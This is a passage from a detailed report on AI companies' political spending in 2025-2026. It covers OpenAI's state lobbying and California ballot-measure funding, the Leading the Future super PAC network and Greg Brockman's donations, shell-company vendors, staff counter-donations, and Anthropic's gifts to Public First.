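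While Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI pursued legislation in the states. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that Lehane's "reverse federalism" aimed to get several large states to pass similar laws, which would together amount to a national standard. Because a developer that sells the same model everywhere can't easily run a separate safety process for each state, matching laws in states as large as California, New York and Illinois would shape what it does in the other 47.

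OpenAI named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as models. According to Axios, the company had influenced the California and New York laws. By September it was adding staff for its work in the states, including a Republican policy specialist who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House. Federal reports don't include the cost of lobbying state legislatures, which falls under each state's disclosure rules. As OpenAI moved its effort to the states, the federal totals became a poorer measure of its lobbying.

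### The change of position in Illinois

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Some of its employees objected. Within weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting the bill and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes as much stronger. The legislature passed SB 315.

SB 315 includes the transparency and reporting duties found in the California and New York laws, and also requires third-party audits of AI developers. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement.

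Staff pressure may have caused the change, but the order of events also fits other explanations. A company that wants states to pass matching laws has a reason to back whichever serious bill can pass, and opposing SB 315 would have meant fighting the kind of law OpenAI was asking Congress to build on. Endorsing the bill also gave OpenAI a better claim to help write the federal version.

Whatever the motive, the endorsement is hard to dismiss as public relations, because the bill would let outside auditors examine OpenAI's work. But OpenAI could support that bill and still want the liability shield in the other one, since an audit requirement applies before anything goes wrong and a shield limits what injured people can recover afterwards. Liability came up again in California.

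### The children's safety campaign in California

OpenAI paid for political campaigning in California on a ballot measure about children's use of chatbots. The dispute began when Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored a bill to strengthen protections for children who use chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

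Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot initiative, a proposed law that Californians vote on directly. OpenAI responded with its own initiative. Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, while OpenAI's largely restated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under the terms of both, the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's milder version could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both.

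The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. Their joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have required companies to use technology to estimate or check users' ages, given parents more control and banned advertising aimed at children (Common Sense Media, 2026).

Other child safety groups were unconvinced. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quoted critics who said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT, so the company had a direct financial interest in whether the measure limited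 such suits.

The sponsors put the initiative on hold, but the campaign committee behind it carried on. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition and had pledged $10 million, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* gives the same figure. How much OpenAI paid is unverified. If it paid the whole pledge, it spent more on this campaign than the $7.23 million it reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026.

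The word "secret" in that headline needs qualifying, because anyone who looked up the committee could have found its connection to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company filed with California's secretary of state in January, shows that the committee's official name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Yet the San Francisco Standard found that several people whose organisations had joined the coalition did not know who was funding it. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" on learning about the funding, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI …*, and some groups withdrew.

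OpenAI later openly acknowledged its support. It praised the coalition in its 3 June agenda, and in August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom to support SB 1119, a children's chatbot safety bill, citing its own "leadership" on the ballot measure.

The June post did not mention any of this, and its wording is consistent with the California money only if read strictly. A state ballot committee is not a super PAC or an employee-funded PAC. The phrase "political candidates or campaigns" is harder to reconcile with the money, because a ballot measure has a campaign too, though in context OpenAI probably meant candidates' campaigns. An earlier sentence is a bigger problem, because it says that many technology companies had started PACs or funded existing ones "to shape the public narrative around AI", and that OpenAI had not. OpenAI was funding the California coalition, which is a political action committee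 in the ordinary sense.

A fair reading is that OpenAI was writing about elections for office, as part of an argument about Leading the Future, and there is no evidence that its claim was false for those elections. But a reader who took the post as a full account of the company's political spending would have been misled. OpenAI also used the post to call on advocacy groups to "be honest about whom they represent", though a few months earlier the coalition had not been honest about this with some of its own members.

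Lehane's February explanation accounts for the California spending better than the June post does. OpenAI sponsored the coalition and was its only funder, so it kept the control it would have lost by giving to someone else's super PAC. The contractor ban also did not prevent this spending, because it does not cover state ballot measures.

### Whether lobbying makes the abstention minor

Critics of the industry see campaign donations and lobbying as parts of one effort. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the spending "continues after successful candidates take office, in the form of lobbying", which it calls a long-established way for big money to influence policy. On this view, a company that makes no campaign donations but pays for access to the winners has given up little. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO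 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". OpenAI's support for SB 315 and Anthropic's gift in February are both counterexamples, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

OpenAI said in the June post that it would make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". This is a reasonable defence of its federal lobbying. The law requires quarterly reports under the company's name, and OpenAI publishes its main positions, which makes up for some of what the forms leave out. Readers can find its position on preemption in the agenda and hold the company to it. The defence is weaker for its lobbying in the states, where records are scattered, and weaker still for the California coalition.

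A lobbyist can offer a legislator arguments, draft text and the prospect of a data centre in her district, but cannot threaten to spend millions of dollars on defeating her at the next election, as a super PAC donor can. By staying out of super PACs, OpenAI gave up the ability to make that threat with its own money, which is the best reason to think that its abstention mattered. How much it mattered depends on whether legislators saw the super PAC that OpenAI's president was funding as separate from OpenAI.

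## Leading the Future and the Brockmans' money

Leading the Future is a network of committees that share donors and directors. Its main super PAC registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. By December 2026 the network had spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks industry money in elections. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave about a third of the money the network's super PACs received from outside donors.

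Two political consultants run the network. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and former New York governor Andrew Cuomo.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, reported that the network promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. The network denies that it opposes all regulation and says it wants a "national regulatory framework". NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. The network's $10 million campaign for preemption in 2025 fits that description.

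### From donor to advertisement

Most donors give to the main super PAC, which is also called Leading the Future. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, and as of early June 2026 it had bought no election advertising itself. It sent each group $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It must have sent more later, because by December 2026 Think Big had spent $18.7 million and American Mission $16.3 million.

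Late in the campaign, the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. Its first advertisements ran in mid-October. The network also has a state committee, American Mission Florida, which backed the Republican Byron Donalds for governor and whose only donor was Leading the Future.

A New Yorker who saw one of the network's advertisements against Alex Bores could have traced much of this money. Bores, a Democratic state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. By law, the advertisement had to name the super PAC behind it, Think Big. Think Big's FEC reports list Leading the Future as its main donor, and Leading the Future's reports list the Brockmans and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The records do not show who made the advertisement, because Think Big paid almost all its money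 to a single company with no public profile.

The money in Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, is harder to trace. The group, led by executive director Nathan Leamer, runs campaigns about AI policy and tries to show public support for the industry's positions, while the super PACs work on elections.

Having one super PAC for each party lets a Democratic candidate accept help from a committee that has never helped a Republican. It also lets political consultants, who usually work for only one party, avoid working for a committee that helps the other. The network treated the parties differently, however. Half its election spending supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining 22%, about $8.2 million, paid for attacks on Bores. Citation Needed lists no spending against any Republican.

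### The Fairshake model

The network copied its design from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors.

Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent it against candidates who opposed the rules crypto companies wanted, and supported actual or potential allies in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost the 2024 Senate primary in California. It also helped to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto. It is hard to say how much Fairshake contributed to Brown's defeat, because Trump won Ohio by about 11 points on the same day.

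A super PAC can influence legislators even if its money decides few races. Legislators who see a colleague lose after a $10 million campaign may avoid the subject that provoked it, and unspent money can have the same effect. That gives a super PAC a reason to announce as large a total as it can.

### Pledges and receipts

The network announced more than $100 million in backing when it launched in late August 2025. By then, its main super PAC had received only one large gift, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz. The table lists every outside gift of $100,000 or more in the available records of the network's federal super PACs, and the Brockmans' unpaid pledge.

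| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, half each, through their firm | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman, half each | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, a start-up investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
| 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
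| 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz, half each, through their firm | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Promised for early 2026 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, not paid |

The gifts received total $75.85 million, and four people gave almost 99% of that. Leading the Future had received $75.5 million by the end of March 2026 and $75.8 million by the end of June. Interest on its bank balance could explain most of the increase, so the network seems to have found no large new donor that spring.

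Published totals are often higher. In January 2026 the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. NOTUS found that the super PACs' reports showed about $51 million raised and just under $50 million in hand. The other $20 million in cash, if it existed, must have belonged to groups that do not file with the FEC, such as Build American AI. The gap of about $74 million in fundraising may consist partly of pledges. The second $25 million instalments from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans would account for $50 million of it.

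A figure of $125 million also appears in an FEC complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), apparently because the complaint counts $50 million twice. It lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and then $50 million from their firm. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the super PAC's filing for January to March, attributes half of the firm's $50 million payment to each founder because partnership gifts also count as gifts from the partners. Without the duplicate, the complaint's list totals $75.1 million instead of $125.1 million.

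Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million is probably too high as well. It seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future gave it to Think Big.

### The Brockmans' gifts

The couple gave another $25 million in September 2025, again half each, to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. They were its largest donors in the six-month reporting period and supplied nearly a quarter of its total, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Donates $25 Million to Pro-Trump Super PAC*, a reposted summary of news coverage. Their 2025 donations to the two super PACs therefore totaled $50 million. This differs from the $50 million they pledged to Leading the Future alone, of which they paid half.

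No other OpenAI executive gave a comparable amount. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reported that Altman's largest gifts in 2025 were the $7,000 for Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. Those two gifts make up all but $3,500 of the Democratic money in the San Francisco Chronicle's count, so very little of that count can date from after his June statement.

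In late December 2025 the Brockmans said they had started making political contributions that year, according to *OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026). Brockman called this "getting involved politically", and he has consistently said that he gave in a personal capacity. Neither statement explains why he chose these two recipients. Both gifts could help someone who wanted federal policy to favour AI development, since the Trump administration was supporting the industry and trying to weaken state AI laws. But OpenAI also had much to gain from the administration's goodwill, and the public record does not show how much Brockman's convictions or his company's interests motivated the gifts.

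He also disagreed with the network on some points. In a May 2026 interview he said he did not agree with all of its spending decisions. In the autumn he was one of six technology executives who signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement, which commits their companies to work with "independent auditors". Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reported for Reuters that Leading the Future was then spending millions to elect members of Congress who opposed restrictions on AI.

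A donor can support audits and still fund opponents of most other rules, so this was not a flat contradiction. But after giving to a super PAC, a donor has no legal right to direct how it spends the money. Brockman's remaining leverage was the $25 million he had promised but not yet paid.

### OpenAI's part in the network

According to Transformer, Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, was one of several people who advised on creating the main super PAC, its two party arms and Build American AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that the network's founders had consulted him but that he "has no current involvement". Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

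OpenAI's June post left out this history, which would have helped readers judge how separate the company was from the network. The history does not contradict the post's statement that OpenAI "does not direct" the network, because that statement was in the present tense.

Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, though that is weak evidence that it is true. If it is, Lehane did much more than give general advice.

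Leamer's text messages are stronger evidence. On 3 May 2026, Leamer, the director of Build American AI, told Transformer that he was "funded by four separate entities" and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how the network divided its work, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. He was describing his own organisation a month before OpenAI's post, and he had no obvious reason to invent a connection to OpenAI.

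The messages show that a senior person in the network regarded OpenAI as a funder with some influence, but not that OpenAI paid anything. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for its president, as many journalists did. That would explain the word "OpenAI" better than it would explain "corporate funders".

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that no part of the network, including its nonprofits, had ever received money from OpenAI. He also said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

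FEC records list no gift from OpenAI to the super PACs, which supports the denials about them. No public record can confirm the denials about Build American AI. The Brockmans' money could also have reached the nonprofit indirectly, since Leamer said that Leading the Future funds it. NOTUS reported one such payment of $5 million in 2025, but the super PAC's accounts show that it spent only about $11 million that year. Of that, $10 million went to Think Big and American Mission, which leaves too little for the reported payment.

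Transformer found a further sign of influence in the network's changing positions. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit bill, soon after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores, one of its authors. Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, had long opposed state AI laws, and another group it backs opposed both measures. The network was therefore moving away from Andreessen Horowitz's position and towards OpenAI's.

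The resemblance was only partial, though. Build American AI announced its support for SB 315 on 28 May but criticised the bill's strictest part, the audit requirement, arguing that audits might become "politicized or ineffective". The network may have been following OpenAI, or adjusting to a bill that had already passed and a public turning against AI.

The evidence supports a close connection between OpenAI and the network at its founding, and a large gift from OpenAI's president, but it does not show that OpenAI gave money or controlled the network in 2026. Outsiders still had reason to link them. After the June post, the OpenAI researcher Shantanu Jain wrote that employees could now show it to "congressional staff", which suggests that people in Congress had been treating the super PAC's views as the company's.

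### Anonymous accounts and Delaware companies

OpenAI's June post also called on groups that campaign on AI not to use "astroturfing", which means presenting an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had been running several anonymous accounts on X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the watchdog group The Midas Project had exposed the accounts.

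The admission shows that the accounts were connected to the network through a contractor, but not whether anyone at Build American AI ordered or knew about them. In May Lorenz had reported a separate campaign in which Build American AI paid social media influencers to promote the US AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. The agency hired for that campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto, who was at the top of the network. Lehane distanced OpenAI from such methods, telling one interviewer that the company was not "so much into the tactics".

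Another dispute concerns who receives the super PACs' money. By late October 2026, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Payments to the two companies made up most of the network's expenses that year.

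Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about the arrangement on 5 May, when the payments totalled about $10.6 million. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, 30 October 2025. Each gave a mail centre in Nevada as its address, and neither had a website. The group found no clients for them outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, including television advertising, text messages and banking fees. Think Big also reported paying them for polling and research.

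Federal law requires a super PAC to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. The FEC made an exception in 1983, when it let Walter Mondale's campaign report payments to its media firm without listing the firm's subcontractors. The firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of these conditions and exist to hide the businesses that do the work.

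The FEC has penalised such concealment before. Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, admitted he had routed payments through his media firm to hide his campaign's use of a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, a different committee from MAGA Inc. They reasoned that a committee must name subcontractors only if the company it pays is merely a conduit. By that reasoning, the payments to Summit Ridge and Lantern could be lawful if the two companies chose and supervised the subcontractors themselves. Campaign Legal Center thinks the commissioners misread the law.

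Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may not have wanted to be seen working for an unpopular cause, or for a network that helps both parties. Secrecy about vendors also makes other rules harder to enforce. If a super PAC and a candidate share a consultant, that can be evidence of illegal coordination, but outsiders can't check for this if they don't know who the consultants are.

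Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal. The evidence against it is circumstantial but detailed, and an investigation could settle the matter quickly by obtaining the two companies' invoices. The FEC could not open one because it needs four commissioners to act on a complaint, and NOTUS reported in May that it had gone more than a year without that many. By late October it still had too few, and the payments had more than tripled.

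### How OpenAI's staff responded

By May 2026 some OpenAI employees were objecting to the company's policy positions and its links with the network. At a tense meeting that month they pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship, an employee told Transformer. On 28 May Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI funded Leading the Future. Four days later Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, previewed the June post for staff, according to Lovely's Semafor article *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026).

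The post pleased some of them. Jason Wolfe, who researches how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, said he was happy the company had published it and that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF". His opposition continued, and by mid-July he was among seven current employees who had together given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns for stricter AI rules.

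Technology workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance in June to counter the AI industry's money. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported a headline figure of $5 million at the launch, but the group had received only $741,778 by 30 June. Leading the Future's main super PAC had received about 100 times as much by then. In October, Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

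Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000, most of the money from OpenAI staff. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Wolfe gave $5,000 each, and Guardrails Alliance said that at least three more employees would appear in later reports. Fearn (2026) traced Cerón Uribe's other donations in the Inc. article *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. They included $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores. His gifts to the two super PACs and three candidates totaled at least $428,000.

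Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He called donating an "easy" decision because Guardrails Alliance was resisting Brockman and other technology billionaires.

The total is therefore weak evidence of how many employees opposed the network. Seven donors are a tiny part of OpenAI's staff, though others gave directly to candidates. Contributors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other congressional candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Who took part in the protest is more significant, because several of the donors study the risks of the technology OpenAI builds, and they put their names in public records to oppose the company's president.

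Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, saw the employees' donations as a good sign for OpenAI because they suggested that staff felt able to criticise and oppose their leaders. Bruce Freed, whose Center for Political Accountability wants companies to disclose more about their political spending, warned that large gifts by executives can pose "a serious risk to a company". As of mid-July, Altman had not responded publicly to his employees' donations.

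### The second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. In February 2026 it told the New York Times that it expected the second payment by the end of March. Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million arrived that month, but the super PAC's report for the quarter lists nothing from the Brockmans. They gave nothing in the next quarter either, as Stan noted.

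The Times reported on 30 September that the couple had dropped the gift. Brockman had told staff in a Slack message in June that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him more fully, including that he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it". The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times.

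Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's words support the claim about pressure from staff, but the payment was already late before the tense meeting in May, so he may have had doubts earlier or simply delayed. Outside pressure was growing too. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign workers signed an open letter urging party leaders to reject the network's money, although Brockman had told his staff about his decision by then.

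Brockman wrote that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". Altman had given reporters much the same answer about his own money about a week earlier. Brockman did not renounce the network or ask for his first $25 million back.

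## Rival spending and the argument for equal standards

Altman's defence of donors in his industry depended on what OpenAI's competitors were doing. He named none of them in the remarks reported on 3 June, but Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI, and the company has given $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of Public First, the network that opposes Leading the Future.

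### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First in November 2025. Sledge reported that the network aimed to counter the influence of Leading the Future, which had launched three months earlier.

The nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three committees tied to it: Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Leading the Future has a similar structure. The main difference is that Leading the Future's largest donors gave to a super PAC, which had to name them, while Public First raises much of its money through the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

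When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift, it said Public First Action wants AI developers to show the public how they manage risks. The group also favours export controls on advanced chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In July 2026 the group began a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

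Carson said in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million. By 30 June the figure was more than $80 million. That included $20 million from the previous ten days, which the organisers attributed to a backlash against super PAC attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. No public filing confirms these totals, and they deserve the same caution as the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised.

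### Anthropic's gifts and their condition

Anthropic announced the first $20 million on 12 February 2026, for reasons similar to those Altman gave in June. It said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards, and that few groups were organising on the other side.

Journalists took Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action for election money. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that super PACs tied to the group planned to back candidates, and the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as going to candidates. Two months later, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence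 elections*, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this before. Anthropic disclosed it only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, so the condition may owe more to legal caution than to a principle about money in elections.

The misunderstanding had helped Public First, which appeared to rival Leading the Future even though Public First's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million by mid-April. Transformer suggested that Public First might be "a paper tiger".

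Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called its latest move to influence US policy. This time the company published the condition and worded it more broadly. Anthropic (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that neither gift could be used to influence the election of a candidate for "federal, state, or local office".

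The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because Anthropic's $40 million could let Public First Action spend up to $20 million more of other donors' money on elections, even if none of Anthropic's money went to them. Lawyers usually advise keeping election work below half of a group's spending. Under that limit, the group could put just under $30 million into elections if it had only the $60 million from other donors. Adding Anthropic's money raises the budget to $100 million and the limit to just under $50 million. These sums assume that the nonprofit itself received and spent the whole amount.

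Education is also hard to distinguish from electioneering. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer noted that because the advertisement did not ask for a vote, it may not have counted as election work.

### Executives and employees

*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 16 July that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC. Many super PACs had to file their reports for April to June the day before, so he probably gave in those months, but it could have been before or after Altman spoke. The donation has no condition that keeps it out of elections. Amodei and five Anthropic employees together gave the super PAC more than $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg figures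 cited in a Ukrainian news item, *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (InternetUA, 2026).

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC that does not focus on AI. Shultz found that Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans and that the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the Trump administration. Altman's gifts to Republicans after the 2024 election could be explained the same way.

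Anthropic's staff have also given directly to candidates, on an unusual scale. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. There were about 70 donors, judging by the average of about $12,500 each, and the three largest donors gave nearly a third of the total. OpenAI's employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, whose own employees have supported some of the same candidates, but the count comes from FEC data that anyone can check.

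Anthropic's employees gave Alex Bores $186,000 and Scott Wiener more than $110,000. At $7,000 per person, Bores's total takes at least 27 donors. These sums are small compared with a super PAC's budget, but the candidate decides how to spend them. A campaign can hire staff, hold rallies and advertise the message it knows works, whereas a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs and pay its own consultants first. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that outside help "can backfire, because you don't have control over it". He said candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before they get help from a super PAC. Direct contributions from dozens of engineers also attract less hostile attention than one cheque from a billionaire, although opponents can still attack a candidate for taking AI money.

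Anthropic registered an employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC can support candidates of both parties. By late May it had raised $119,019 and had not chosen any candidates.

In a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the money from OpenAI's employees would count for Anthropic. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the largest donors among OpenAI's staff backed Bores, which put them on the same side as Anthropic's staff and executives, while OpenAI's president funded the network attacking him.

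### Meta and other spenders

Meta also competes with OpenAI, and it planned to spend more on elections than Anthropic's executives and staff combined. In August and September 2025 it set up one super PAC for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere. By February 2026 it had added committees for Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois, and the New York Times put its planned spending at $65 million. Its actual spending by November is unverified. FEC totals for the midterms largely exclude this money because it was for state races.

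Meta wanted to elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry. Its spending therefore did not pose the kind of threat to OpenAI that Altman described, and could even have helped OpenAI by discouraging strict state laws. The same is true of Innovation Council Action, which is led by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich and planned to spend $100 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) groups it with Leading the Future as a supporter of preemption. Among OpenAI's large competitors, only Anthropic was funding the other side.

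### Who moved first

| Date | Donor or group | Move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Altman; Tools for Humanity | $1 million for Trump's inauguration; $5 million for MAGA Inc. |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future | Launches with a promise of more than $100 million |
| August and September 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz; the Brockmans | $25 million each for Leading the Future |
| August and September 2025 | Meta | Sets up super PACs for state races |
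| November 2025 | Carson and Stewart | Launch Public First |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | Second $25 million for Leading the Future |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | Announces first $20 million for Public First Action |
| 3 April 2026 | Anthropic | Registers AnthroPAC |
| 3 June 2026 | Altman | Says he has no plans to donate |
| June 2026 | Brockman | Tells staff he has no plans to donate more |
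| 30 June 2026 | Public First Action | Says it has raised more than $80 million |
| 16 July 2026 | Amodei | His $1 million gift becomes public |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic | Announces second $20 million |

Leading the Future's supporters can reply, with some justification, that well-funded groups that wanted AI regulation were already active before it launched. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had supported work on AI risk for about a decade. By 2023 its grants were helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's harms, though that article appeared a year after Leading the Future's launch.

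The reply holds for research, advocacy and advice to Congress, but not for elections. The available records show no super PAC for AI safety close to Leading the Future's scale before August 2025. Campaign Legal Center dates the start of the AI industry's heavy political spending earlier, to late 2024, when companies and executives, including Altman, were courting the incoming Trump administration.

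Public First still had not caught up with Leading the Future when Altman spoke. In June, Transformer put campaign advertising by Leading the Future and its affiliates at more than $18 million. At about the same time, the New York Times put the two networks' combined spending at nearly $24 million, as quoted in *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* on the technology blog Pixel Envy. The two figures may not cover exactly the same dates, but they suggest that Leading the Future accounted for roughly three-quarters of the money, and that Public First was the one fighting back in the spring of 2026.

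### What an equal standard would require

Altman's remark contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, about fairness, is that people should not blame OpenAI for conduct they accept from its competitors. The second is a prediction that if rivals spend on elections and OpenAI does not, the rules will be written against OpenAI.

Fairness requires comparing like with like:

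| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company money to super PACs | None, according to OpenAI | None known |
| Company money to advocacy nonprofits | None, according to OpenAI | $40 million, not for use in elections |
| Company money for a state ballot measure | $10 million pledged in California | None known |
| Employee-funded PAC | None | AnthroPAC |
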